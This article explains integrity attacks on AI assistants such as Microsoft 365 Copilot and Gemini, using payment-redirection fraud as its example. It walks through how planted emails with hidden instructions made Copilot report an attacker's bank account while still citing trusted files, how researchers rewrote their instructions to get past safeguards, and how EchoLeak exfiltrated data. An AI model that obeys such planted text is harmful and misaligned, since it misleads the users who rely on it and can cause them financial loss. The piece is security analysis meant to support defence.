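# Integrity attacks on AI assistants: how an attacker can falsify the facts a model reports to its user

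## How an assistant comes by the facts it reports

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and does small jobs in response to requests in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, which is software trained on a very large amount of text to write a likely continuation of the text it receives. Many companies have connected these assistants to their email, file stores and business systems, and their employees now ask the assistant for information they used to look up.

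In an integrity attack on an AI assistant, an attacker tries to make the assistant give its user false information of the attacker's choosing. The attack is most useful to the attacker when the user is about to act on the answer. Suppose an accounts clerk asks the company's assistant, "What are the bank details of our supplier?", copies the account number from the reply into a payment form and sends the money. If an attacker has got his own account number into that reply, as researchers have done in a demonstration on Microsoft's Copilot, the money goes to him. The clerk may notice nothing until the supplier asks why nobody has paid. How an attacker could change the account number depends on where the assistant gets it.

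### From the question to the answer

An assistant asked for a supplier's bank details almost certainly looks them up when it gets the question, rather than recalling them from training. Microsoft calls this "grounding", which it defines as connecting a response to real information such as emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and anything the user attaches. Bank details are private and they change, so a model trained months ago on mostly public text is unlikely to contain them. A company could train a model further on its own documents, but according to Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Microsoft does not do this for its customers because the training is expensive and the resulting model might reveal information to employees who aren't allowed to read it.

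Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, is a useful example because Microsoft has published how it handles a question. The app sends the clerk's question to a coordinating program, which Connell calls the orchestrator in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*. The orchestrator identifies what further information the question needs, searches the company's data for it, and adds what it finds to the question. It then sends the result, which Microsoft calls a "modified prompt", to the language model, which writes a reply. Before the clerk sees the reply, Copilot goes back to the company's data for more processing. Microsoft lists checks for security, compliance, privacy and responsible use at this stage, but it does not list a comparison of the answer with the source record, which is the entry an organisation treats as authoritative for a fact, such as the supplier's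 line in the accounts system.

The search step is retrieval: it looks through emails, files or the web and puts the best matches in front of the model. Copilot searches in two ways at once. One is the familiar match on keywords. The other works on meaning, and relies on an index in which each piece of text has a vector, a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The software turns the question into a vector *q* as well and looks for documents whose vectors *d* lie near it. A common measure of nearness in systems of this kind is the cosine of the angle between the two,

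cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

which approaches 1 as the two vectors come to point the same way. Microsoft gives the example of a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work: the search also picks up messages with words such as "elated" or "amazed". In the same way the clerk's question can find a message about "remittance information" that never mentions bank details.

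Such a score measures how closely a text bears on the question. It doesn't distinguish an email with the wrong account number for a supplier from one with the right number, because both are about the supplier's bank details. Microsoft also ranks results by other signals, including the user's working relationships, so a message from a close colleague may rank above one from a stranger. This helps a little, but it still ranks sources by relevance to the user, and a stranger's message may be the only recent one on the subject.

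Copilot retrieves only what the clerk already has permission to read, and Microsoft enforces this with the same controls as in its other services. But these controls don't restrict who wrote the text. The same search covers the company's file store, which may accept documents only from employees, and the clerk's mailbox, which accepts messages from anybody who has the address and gets past the spam filter. Microsoft indexes a user's mailbox in near real time and new files on shared sites daily, so a message can be used in an answer soon after it arrives.

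### What the model receives

The matches become part of the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents, tool results and memory. The assistant's developer provides the instructions, which the clerk normally doesn't see. They define the model's job, its tone and what it should refuse.

Tool results are text that other programs return when the assistant calls them. A tool might search the web, read a calendar or query a database. Companies can also use what Microsoft calls connectors to bring data from outside systems into the pool that Copilot searches. If the clerk's company has connected its accounts system, the supplier's source record may be among the matches, alongside any emails and PDF invoices that mention an account number. If it has not, Copilot can find only the emails and invoices.

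Memory is the set of notes an assistant keeps between conversations. Microsoft says Copilot's memory automatically saves key information from chats, such as the user's work goals and recurring tasks, so that later answers fit the user better. Memory is on by default, though users and administrators can turn it off. A note saved in March can still be in the assistant's context when it answers a question in June, after the user has forgotten the conversation the note came from.

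The model uses all this to write a sentence or two that includes an account number, and the interface adds links that let the clerk open the email or file behind the answer. Microsoft tells users to review these sources and "confirm critical details" before acting, and warns that Copilot can give outdated answers if a user points it at an earlier version of a file. So a company that keeps several versions of a supplier's details may get the wrong one back even without an attacker. An attacker can exploit this weakness by adding a false version.

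### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary accounting software keeps its instructions apart from its data. It treats a supplier's name only as an entry in a field, so if a company were registered as "Pay Me Twice Ltd", the software would print that name on the remittance slip and pay once. Programmers learned to be strict about this separation because of SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. The standard fix is to send the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

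A language model does not separate instructions from data as firmly as a database does. Its context is one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), which contains the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and a stranger's email. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, and can train the model to give their instructions more weight than the contents of an email. These measures make the model less likely to treat text in the email as instructions, but they don't rule this out, whereas a database's separate channels do.

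Prompt injection takes advantage of this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. Early experiments on applications built on the model GPT-3 used it to turn an application away from its intended task or to make it reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user or operator. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly, because the victim's own question leads it to read the material.

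The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which compares processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code on one's own computer. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and their own test applications. Text on a web page that was invisible to the human reader could still steer the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar when the user had that page open. These demonstrations used systems from early 2023 and cannot show how often such an attack would succeed on a current one. The argument about the single stream applies to any assistant that puts retrieved text and instructions into one context.

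Planted content is any text an attacker has placed where the assistant will read it, whether it contains instructions or only false facts. An attacker who wants to change an account number may not need instructions, only a forged notice that the supplier has changed banks. If retrieval selects the notice, the model may repeat the number in it because it best matches the question, as the assistant's makers built it to do with a genuine notice.

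### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually classify harms to information by whether they breach its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see the information can see it. Integrity means that the information is correct and that nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means that people can get the information when they need it. An attacker who reads the supplier's account number breaches its confidentiality, one who replaces it with another number breaches its integrity, and one who shuts down the system that holds it breaches its availability.

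Greshake and colleagues found that indirect prompt injection could threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their "information gathering" category covers the theft of a user's personal data and chat sessions, and "availability" covers attacks that make the assistant useless. "Manipulated content" covers integrity attacks, in which an attacker makes the assistant give wrong summaries of documents, emails or search results. They described the model as a layer between the user and the information that attackers can manipulate and users may trust too much.

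Measures that protect confidentiality can leave integrity unprotected. Copilot's permission rules stop the clerk from reading the directors' salaries through the assistant. They don't protect against a forged notice in the clerk's own inbox, because the clerk is allowed to read that message and so is the assistant acting for the clerk.

### Payment-redirection fraud before assistants

Criminals were falsifying account numbers long before assistants could read email. In payment-redirection fraud, a fraudster tricks a payer into sending him money owed to a real supplier, employee or seller. Because the debt is real, the victim expects to pay it and the amount looks right, so the fraudster only has to change the account number. Often he has broken into a mailbox and can see which payment is due and when.

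The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes two cases from 2025 that involved the same bank account. (IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the public reports online crime to the FBI.) In March, an elderly buyer in Missouri who was about to close on a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company, the firm that handles the money in an American house sale. The buyer followed its instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI asked the banks to freeze the receiving account and learned that its owner was also a fraud victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon reported a loss of over $6 million, wired to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank was able to recall it.

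Attackers target wages as well as invoices. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes a group that took over Canadian employees' work accounts through a fake sign-in page, then wrote to their personnel departments about changing direct-deposit details. In the case where Microsoft confirmed a direct loss, the personnel department replied with instructions for making the change, and an inbox rule the attackers had set up hid the reply from the employee. The attackers then signed in to the payroll system as the employee and entered their own bank account details. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the fraud, because the message came from the employee's own mailbox.

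The FBI counts most fraud of this kind as business email compromise, a scam aimed at people who make legitimate transfers of funds. The category is somewhat wider than payment redirection and includes, for example, a forged order in a chief executive's name to make a payment that nobody owes. The last column below shows the reported loss divided by the number of complaints.

| Year | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
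| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | about $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | about $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

In 2025 business email compromise made up about 2.5% of complaints to the center and nearly 15% of the money lost. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The average loss from business email compromise was about six times the average across all types of crime, which was $20,699. That helps explain why criminals bother to falsify account numbers.

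These figures cover only reported losses, and CyberScoop (2026) points out that an unknown number of victims never report. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives a much larger total of $55.5 billion in worldwide "exposed" losses over 305,033 incidents from October 2013 to December 2023. WaterISAC, a security body for the water industry, notes from an earlier edition that "exposed" losses include attempted as well as actual losses. The total is not comparable with the yearly figures because it includes these attempted losses and draws on police and bank filings as well as complaints.

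Victims who act quickly can get some of the money back. In 2025 the FBI started its freezing procedure in 3,900 cases involving various kinds of fraud and a total of $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The FBI stresses speed because thieves move the money on to other accounts. Recovery therefore depends partly on how soon the victim discovers the fraud, and a payer who believes the account number is right has no reason to check it again.

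The FBI counted 135 complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of the category's total. Its examples are chatbot-written emails that imitate a company's officers and cloned voices that ask for a wire payment. In both, the criminal uses AI to deceive a person directly, rather than falsifying what the victim's own assistant reports. The count depends on what victims noticed and reported, and a clerk who copied a false number from an assistant's answer might well report only that the company had paid the wrong account.

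## How falsifying an answer differs from jailbreaking, data theft and ordinary error

A clerk who copies a wrong account number from an assistant's reply is the victim of an integrity attack only if someone deliberately put the number there. The model might instead have invented it or taken it from an old invoice. The company may lose the same money in each case, but different measures would have prevented the loss, so the attack is worth defining exactly.

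### A definition

Take a question *q*, such as the clerk's request for a supplier's bank details. Let *v* be the true answer, which is the number of the account the supplier really uses. Let *C* be the context the assistant assembles for the question, and *A*(*q*, *C*) the answer it then gives. Without interference the assistant gets it right:

*A*(*q*, *C*) = *v*.

The attacker writes some planted content *p*, which may be only a forged notice, and puts it where the assistant will read it. The attack succeeds if

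*A*(*q*, *C* + *p*) = *v′*,

where *v′* is a false answer that the attacker chose in advance, here the number of his own account. Meanwhile the assistant's answer to any other question *r* stays as it was:

*A*(*r*, *R′*) = *A*(*r*, *R*),

where *R* is the context for *r* before the attack and *R′* is the context for *r* after it.

The attacker wants other answers to stay normal because users would soon stop trusting an assistant that got everything wrong. Retrieval often keeps those answers normal without any extra work by the attacker. A forged notice about one supplier's bank details is a poor match for a question about next week's meetings, so the search leaves it out, *R′* is identical to *R*, and the assistant answers as usual. Planted content is harder to confine once it is in a long conversation or in memory. In tests on 2023 systems, Greshake and colleagues found that the model usually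 kept following injected instructions for the rest of the session.

A language model's output is partly random, so the equations hold only with some probability. The attack success rate estimates the probability that *A*(*q*, *C* + *p*) = *v′*. This rate is easy to interpret when the answer is an account number, because an assistant would almost never produce the attacker's number by chance. But an assistant may give the false answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a supplier has passed an audit, fairly often even without an attack, so a tester has to compare the rate with the planted content to the rate without it.

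### Where the published taxonomies put it

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a voluntary vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. They sort attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's aim. Three of the aims (to break availability, integrity or privacy) also appear in their taxonomy of attacks on older, predictive systems. They add a fourth for generative AI, which they call misuse enablement.

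In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that serves the attacker's objectives instead. In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use, such as training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The false account number is an integrity violation. The company wants the clerk to ask for bank details and the assistant to supply them, so nobody has evaded a restriction on use.

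The taxonomy's index also separates integrity attacks from misuse. It lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, but lists only direct prompt injection under misuse. This makes sense, because a user who wants forbidden output from a model can usually ask for it directly. Vassilev and colleagues point out that indirect injection often harms the user.

NIST's integrity category is wider than the definition above. It includes summaries with arbitrary errors, answers that hide certain sources, recommendations of fraudulent products, and agents that carry out an attacker's task. The entry closest to the supplier case is "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker adds material to the documents an assistant searches so that the assistant gives a chosen output to specific questions.

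Greshake and colleagues organised their 2023 taxonomy by threat because they expected particular techniques to go out of date. It has categories for stolen information, manipulated content, lost availability, fraud, intrusion and malware. The supplier case belongs to two of these, since the attacker manipulates content in order to commit fraud. In their examples of fraud, however, the assistant sends the user to a fake sign-in page or asks for a password. The user has to do something extra, which may make them suspicious, whereas the clerk was going to pay the supplier anyway.

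Greshake and colleagues also distinguished manipulated content, which corrupts the task the user asked for, from attacks that give the model a malicious "side task". In one demonstration of manipulated content, injected text made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, and in another it gave the answers a political slant. They called the wrong summaries an "untargeted integrity attack" because nobody had chosen the wrong output beforehand. An untargeted attack might be enough to spread confusion, but it would be useless for redirecting a payment, which has to reach one particular account.

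They also observed that the model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the injected claim. They thought follow-up questions from the user, such as a request for reasons, might have prompted these searches. So if the clerk doubts a false answer and asks the assistant to justify it, the assistant may only produce more support for it.

### Six cases compared

The table compares an integrity attack with five other cases in which an assistant contributes to harm. The entries describe typical cases, and some real attacks belong in more than one row.

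| Case | Who attacks | Who suffers | Rule broken | Does the output look harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity attack | An outsider who can place text where the assistant will read it | The user, and anyone relying on the user | The assistant's answers should be true | No, it looks like a correct answer |
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | Usually other people, whom the output helps the user to harm | The developer's limits on what the model may produce | Usually yes |
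| Data leak | An outsider who can place text where the assistant will read it | The user or the organisation that owns the data | Only entitled people may see the data | Sometimes, if the reply contains an odd link or image |
| Agent made to act wrongly | Usually an outsider | The user, or people affected by the action | The agent should do only what its user asked | Often, because the action matches no request |
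| Invented fact | Nobody | The user | The assistant's answers should be true | No |
| Assistant as a fraudster's tool | Someone using a hijacked account | The account's owner, colleagues and the company | Only the owner may use the account | No, each request resembles office work |

### Why filters do not react to a wrong account number

Developers defend against jailbreaks mainly by training the model to refuse and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Both defences depend on recognising a type of content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Greshake and colleagues observed such filters in Bing Chat, which ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak and deleted an answer about bomb-making partway through.

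The clerk's exchange contains nothing of a forbidden type. Asking for a supplier's bank details is a normal request, and an account number is the right sort of reply. The true answer, "The account number is *v*", and the false one, "The account number is *v′*", differ only in their digits, so a filter that examines only the answer's text has no basis for blocking one and passing the other. It must either block both, which makes the assistant useless for this job, or pass both, which lets the attack succeed. To tell them apart, the filter would have to check the number against the source record, and harmful-content filters do not check facts.

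The attacker chooses *v′*, so he can make the false answer believable. A filter might catch an absurdly large dose of a medicine, and a nurse probably would, but the attacker can choose a plausible dose instead. A false account number takes little effort to make believable, since few people know what a supplier's number should look like.

Developers can also filter incoming material, and they train models to ignore instructions found in it. These defenses can work when the planted content contains instructions, but it is much harder to defend against content that is merely false or misleading. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes systems that try to separate malicious input from ordinary input before an agent reads it. According to OpenAI, well-developed attacks make this task as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary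 context.

OpenAI also reports that most attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party. By its own account, most of the attacks it knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. It gives no overall success rate, and one emailed attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. Still, a model can learn to refuse such requests because it can recognise when it is being asked to send private data to a stranger. It can also recognise when an employee is asking for a supplier's account number, but its developers want it to answer that request.

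### Data leaks and misdirected agents

A leak can begin in the same way as an integrity attack. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 and reported privately to Microsoft. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, the attacker only had to send an employee one ordinary-looking business email. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's material and followed the email's hidden instructions. It put sensitive details into a web address in its reply, and the app opened that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

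Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data theft in a production system. The only known thefts were the researchers' own tests, so we can conclude that the attack was possible but not how common such attacks are.

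EchoLeak had to send information out, so blocking outgoing links and images would have stopped it. This would not protect the clerk, because the false number only has to get from the assistant to the clerk, who then makes the payment. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping text from outside the company separate from internal documents and instructing the model not to obey commands in the outside text. These measures are relevant to both attacks, but a model that ignores commands in an outside email may still accept a bank account number from it.

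Companies may give leaks more attention than falsified answers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes both a property listing that tricks the assistant into recommending an apartment that doesn't suit the user and an email that leads an agent to hand over the user's bank statements. In the same article, OpenAI offers rewards to outside researchers who demonstrate a realistic way to expose user data, but mentions no reward for demonstrating a falsified answer. It is reasonable to worry more about stolen bank statements than about a poor apartment recommendation, but a falsified account number for a large payment can be worse than either.

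Here, an agent is an assistant that can take actions such as sending an email or buying something. NIST treats a hijacked agent as an integrity violation because the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's. A developer can often guard against this by making the agent ask the user before it acts. OpenAI, for example, says that ChatGPT's agent pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase. A user who never asked for a purchase should recognize the attack when the agent asks to confirm one.

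The two attacks overlap when an agent looks up a fact and then acts on it. If the clerk tells an agent to pay the supplier and the agent retrieves the false account number, it follows the clerk's instruction but sends the money to the attacker. If the agent pauses for confirmation, the clerk sees the correct supplier and amount but the wrong account number, and can catch the error only by comparing that number with a reliable record.

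### Errors nobody intended

Language models sometimes invent facts, which is called hallucination. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) separates inherent risks, which include errors and hallucinations, from adversarial risks, which come from people acting deliberately. The NIST taxonomy described in the slides covers only adversarial risks. A user usually can't tell from a single reply whether a false answer came from an error or an attack.

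An account number that a model invents by mistake probably belongs to nobody. Many formats, including the IBAN used across Europe, contain check digits, so payment software rejects nearly all numbers made up at random. An attacker's number belongs to a real account and passes this check. Even if a payment to an invented number goes through, the recipient, unlike the attacker, was not waiting to move the money on.

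Accuracy tests are also much more likely to detect ordinary errors than attacks. Suppose an assistant gives the right bank details for all of a company's 1,000 suppliers until an attacker falsifies one. It is still right for 99.9% of them, and a tester who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of including the falsified one. The attacker can choose the supplier the company owes the most. Average accuracy is therefore a better guide to the risk from random errors than to the risk from an attacker who chooses which answer to falsify.

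An investigator who can see what the assistant retrieved has a better chance of telling whether a wrong number was invented, outdated or falsified. An invented number appears in none of the retrieved documents, an outdated number appears in a document that somebody wrote honestly, and a falsified number appears in planted content. The investigator therefore needs both the retrieved text and a record of where it came from and who could have written it.

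### When the fraudster is the one using the assistant

An assistant can also help redirect a payment without telling anyone a false account number. The email-security company Barracuda described a simulation of this in *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, published in August 2026. In the simulation, attackers who had already taken over an employee's mailbox used the employee's own Copilot to work out who ran the company and then to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive trusted the message and followed its link, which gave the attackers control of a second, more powerful account.

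The attackers then asked the chief executive's Copilot for a summary of recent financial emails. It found a $247,500 wire transfer awaiting final approval. They had Copilot write to the finance team in the chief executive's usual tone, asking it to change the recipient's bank details. The finance team made the change and sent the money to the attackers' account. The team's reply confirming the change never reached the chief executive, because the attackers had set the mailbox to forward it to themselves.

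In Barracuda's simulation, Copilot gave accurate answers throughout. It took the attackers for the chief executive because they were using the chief executive's account, and it was an email that deceived the finance team. Barracuda says the attack is "not fundamentally new" and that the assistant made the attackers faster and more effective but gave them no access they didn't already have. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, and we can't tell from a simulation how often a real finance team would agree to the change. But the sequence closely resembles the payment-redirection frauds that criminals already commit by hand.

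Better account protection would have stopped the simulated attackers at the start, but it may not stop an integrity attack, because the attacker may never log in to anything. An attacker could also combine the two methods. A fraudulent message about new bank details stays in the finance team's mailboxes even if nobody acts on it, and a team member's assistant might retrieve it weeks later when asked where to send the payment.

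### The argument that it is a jailbreak after all

Many security specialists use "jailbreak" more broadly. In his talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot* at the 2024 Black Hat security conference, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed Copilot giving out false bank details for a supplier. According to his slides, an attacker needs a way in, a "jailbreak (control instructions)" and a way to get data out or cause some other impact. The jailbreak here is the step at which planted text takes control of the model. Bargury compares the whole sequence to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's computer.

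Other sources also blur the line between jailbreaking and other attacks. Greshake and colleagues wrote that they used "jailbreaking" to make Bing Chat give false summaries. The NIST taxonomy's glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user, but its section on indirect injection includes jailbreaking among the techniques for violating integrity. Pillar Security, a company in the field, notes that two widely used threat catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

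Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has complained that people use it when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). In his definitions, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines untrusted text with its developer's trusted instructions. By these definitions, Bargury's attack is prompt injection because it reaches Copilot through text that Copilot retrieves.

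Much of the disagreement disappears if we use "jailbreak" for a technique and "integrity attack" for an aim. An attacker can use text that overrides the developer's instructions, which Bargury would call a jailbreak, to give the user a false account number, and could use the same technique to steal data. Whatever the technique is called, the attacker in the supplier case is an outsider, the user is the victim, and the reply looks like a correct answer.

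The technique affects what a defender can detect. A filter on incoming material can look for instructions meant to control the assistant, but a forged notice that only states a new account number includes no such instructions, so it contains no jailbreak in Bargury's sense. A filter also can't identify the forgery from its wording alone, because a genuine notice from a supplier that has changed banks could use the same words.

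## A worked case: the supplier bank details that Copilot got wrong

On 8 August 2024, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, Michael Bargury and his Zenity colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat showed how a single email from outside a company could change the bank details that Microsoft 365 Copilot gave an employee. The email contained the attacker's account number, presented as that of a supplier, TechCorp Solutions, along with instructions to Copilot that a human reader would not see. When the employee later asked for TechCorp's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's number and cited a respectable-looking source.

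The employee did not have to open the email. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Bargury says a Teams message or a calendar invitation would also have worked. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, points out that the attacker did not need to break into someone's email account first, which several other attacks in the same presentation required.

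The most detailed breakdown of the attack is in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue has included the case since March 2025 as "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider" (AML.CS0026). The entry divides the attack into 14 steps, from the researchers' first look at Copilot to the loss a victim would suffer.

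### What the researchers had to learn first

Six of the 14 steps came before the researchers sent anything. They first established that Copilot indexes every email that arrives in a mailbox, whether or not the recipient opens it. According to the slides from Black Hat, Copilot also did not distinguish between external and internal messages. Microsoft could have stopped the attack here by keeping strangers' emails out of the index, but users want Copilot to summarise their mail, and much of it comes from outside the company. Indexing only opened messages would interfere less with these summaries, but it would do little to protect a clerk who opens everything.

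The researchers also needed their own copy of Copilot. They questioned it and studied its replies to learn how it separated the parts of its context and what its search function was called. They then wrote their instructions by trial and error on this copy, where the victim company could not see the failures. A defender can do little about such preparation, because an attacker can buy the same product. If Microsoft changed Copilot's internal labels, an email written for the old ones might stop working, but the attacker could learn the new ones from his own copy.

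Finally, the attacker had to predict the general sense of the question, though not its exact words. Bargury calls this very easy and gives the example of "summarize my email", which Microsoft suggests to users. A question about a supplier's bank details is a little harder to anticipate. Bargury writes that the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the company's systems, but for this attack he does need the name of a supplier and the address of somebody likely to pay it. He could often find both on the internet, since suppliers like to advertise who their customers are.

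### From the inbox to the search results

The email included a short passage that gave the attacker's account number as TechCorp's and was written to match the expected question closely enough for Copilot's search to retrieve it. The rest of the email contained instructions for Copilot, which the researchers hid from human readers. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), based on a preview Bargury gave before the talk, describes the email as harmless-looking, so an employee who did open it might have seen nothing wrong.

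A scanner that examined all the text in the email might have caught the attack at this stage, because text that software can read but the recipient can't is suspicious in itself. Bargury told TechTarget that companies already scan incoming email for malware before it reaches an inbox and need to do the same for hidden instructions.

Once the email was in the mailbox, the attacker didn't need to know when the next payment was due, because the instructions would take effect whenever a search retrieved the email. MITRE classifies this as persistence. Deleting the email would presumably have ended the threat, but an employee has little reason to delete a message that looks harmless or that they have never noticed.

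When somebody asked for bank details, Copilot searched the mailbox as well as the accounts system, and found the email. The attack would have failed if Copilot had searched only the accounts system. The researchers had also laid out the false passage so that the model would treat it as an extract from a real document. To prevent this, Copilot would have needed to mark where each document starts and ends in a way that nobody could imitate from inside an email.

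### The attempt that failed

The researchers had found in earlier experiments that a model does not necessarily use a planted document it receives. Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* describes these experiments, which used planted files instead of emails. The researchers began with a harmless goal, making Copilot print ten emojis instead of doing what its user had asked. This worked when the user asked for a summary of the planted file, and also when the user asked about katanas, a type of Japanese sword, without mentioning the file.

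The researchers then tried a similar file with a question about the bank details of a company called Gamma Inc. This time the attack had no effect, and Copilot gave the details from the real Excel spreadsheet.

They rewrote the instructions, and the new version worked, although Microsoft's safeguards sometimes blocked it. They reported that after more changes it worked consistently, even when Copilot's search also found other files.

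The attack most likely failed at first because Copilot had a spreadsheet with exactly the information the user wanted about Gamma Inc, whereas it probably had no other document about katanas. If so, a company gains some protection by keeping its source records where the assistant can find them. But the protection is weak, because the researchers got past it by rewriting their instructions.

The experiment provides less evidence about planted content that contains only a false fact. The file aimed at Gamma Inc apparently still contained a request for emojis, which have nothing to do with bank details. A forged notice with a different account number would have conflicted more directly with the spreadsheet, but the researchers did not test one here.

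### The instruction and the reference

The email in the Black Hat demonstration contained instructions for Copilot to use it as the only source and to ignore anything else the search had found, including the true bank details if they were among the results.

The attack would have failed at this point if the model had not followed instructions in an email, or if a filter had detected and removed them. Bargury writes that his team identified ten security mechanisms in Copilot and that all ten failed to prevent the attack. He adds that Microsoft's wider security products, including its prompt injection detector, had not stopped or detected it as of 11 August 2024.

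Ten failures is less damning than it sounds, because some of these mechanisms had a different purpose. Those listed on the slides include measures against data leaks, such as limiting Copilot's internet access to Bing and removing links and images from its replies.

Bargury also claims that if Microsoft blocked the wording he used, he could find a replacement in a few minutes on average and a few hours at most. He gives no test results for this, but the claim is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the researchers found a way past a block.

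Copilot cites its sources, so an employee might have become suspicious on seeing that the bank details came from a stranger's email. To prevent this, the researchers also included instructions about what to cite. According to Bargury, Copilot changed the bank details but kept its references to the original files, so the employee would see the attacker's details alongside the name of a file they had reason to trust.

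This was possible because the answer and the details of its sources reach the screen separately. The model writes the answer, but it never sees the source details that the app receives and displays. Evidently, nothing in the demonstration compared the two. A program that looked for the account number in the cited file would have caught the mismatch without knowing which number was correct. An employee who opened the file could also have caught it. Bargury acknowledged on one slide that references make detection possible, then implied with a joke that people don't always check them.

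The last step in MITRE's entry is financial harm, which occurs only if the victim makes the transfer using the false details. At this point the attacker just needs an account that can receive the money. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would still stop the attack, even though every earlier safeguard had failed.

### Microsoft's response

Zenity reported the findings to Microsoft through coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a vendor about a flaw and work with it on when to publish. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* quotes part of Microsoft's statement to the technology news site The Register. In that part, Microsoft thanked Bargury for "identifying and responsibly reporting these techniques" and said it was investigating and continuously improving its systems to identify and mitigate such threats. In the rest of the statement, which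 MITRE quotes, Microsoft recommended its own security products to customers. Microsoft did not dispute in the statement that the attack worked, nor did it announce a fix.

Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response also told Wired that the company was working with Bargury on the vulnerabilities, Lazzaro reports. Bargury confirmed this and described the experience as very positive. His main criticism was that customers could not properly monitor what Copilot was doing without buying another Microsoft product. This matters for integrity attacks because investigating one depends on seeing what Copilot retrieved, though Zenity, as a security vendor, would benefit from better access.

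MITRE's entry, last revised in November 2025, still mentions no specific fix. Microsoft may have blocked the attack without saying so, so it is unclear whether the same email would work today. Researchers have continued to find flaws in Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a later group, catalogued as CVE-2026-24299 and since patched, which included a way to tamper with Copilot's long-term memory.

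### The repeat on Google Gemini

Bargury and Sharbat returned to Black Hat in August 2025 with AgentFlayer, Zenity Labs' (2025) name for a collection of attacks on assistants from several companies. In three of the demonstrations that SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes, the researchers stole data from ChatGPT, the programming assistant Cursor, and an assistant built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants.

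In the integrity attack demonstrated on Google's Gemini, the victim asked for a customer's bank account and Gemini supplied the attacker's. A company that owed the customer a refund could have lost the money in the same way as the supplier's payment. The demonstration supports what Lazzaro had written a year earlier, that the problem was "in no way unique to Microsoft" because its competitors were building the same type of assistant.

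Zenity and the vendors gave different accounts of which flaws had been fixed. Zenity said that the weaknesses in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio had been patched, but that the other vendors had marked the findings about their products "won't fix". Google told SecurityWeek that it had recently deployed "new, layered defenses that fix this type of issue". Salesforce, whose Einstein assistant was also a target, said it had fixed its flaw on 11 July, almost four weeks before the talk.

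The accounts may be compatible, since a vendor can decline to treat a report as a bug and later introduce a general defence that happens to cover it. In its statement, Google did not say when it deployed the defences or how often they stop an attack, and it referred readers to a company blog post for details. Google also said that prompt injection was largely a subject of academic research and that attackers rarely used it in practice. Even if this was right in 2025, rare use by criminals does not show how well the attack would have worked.

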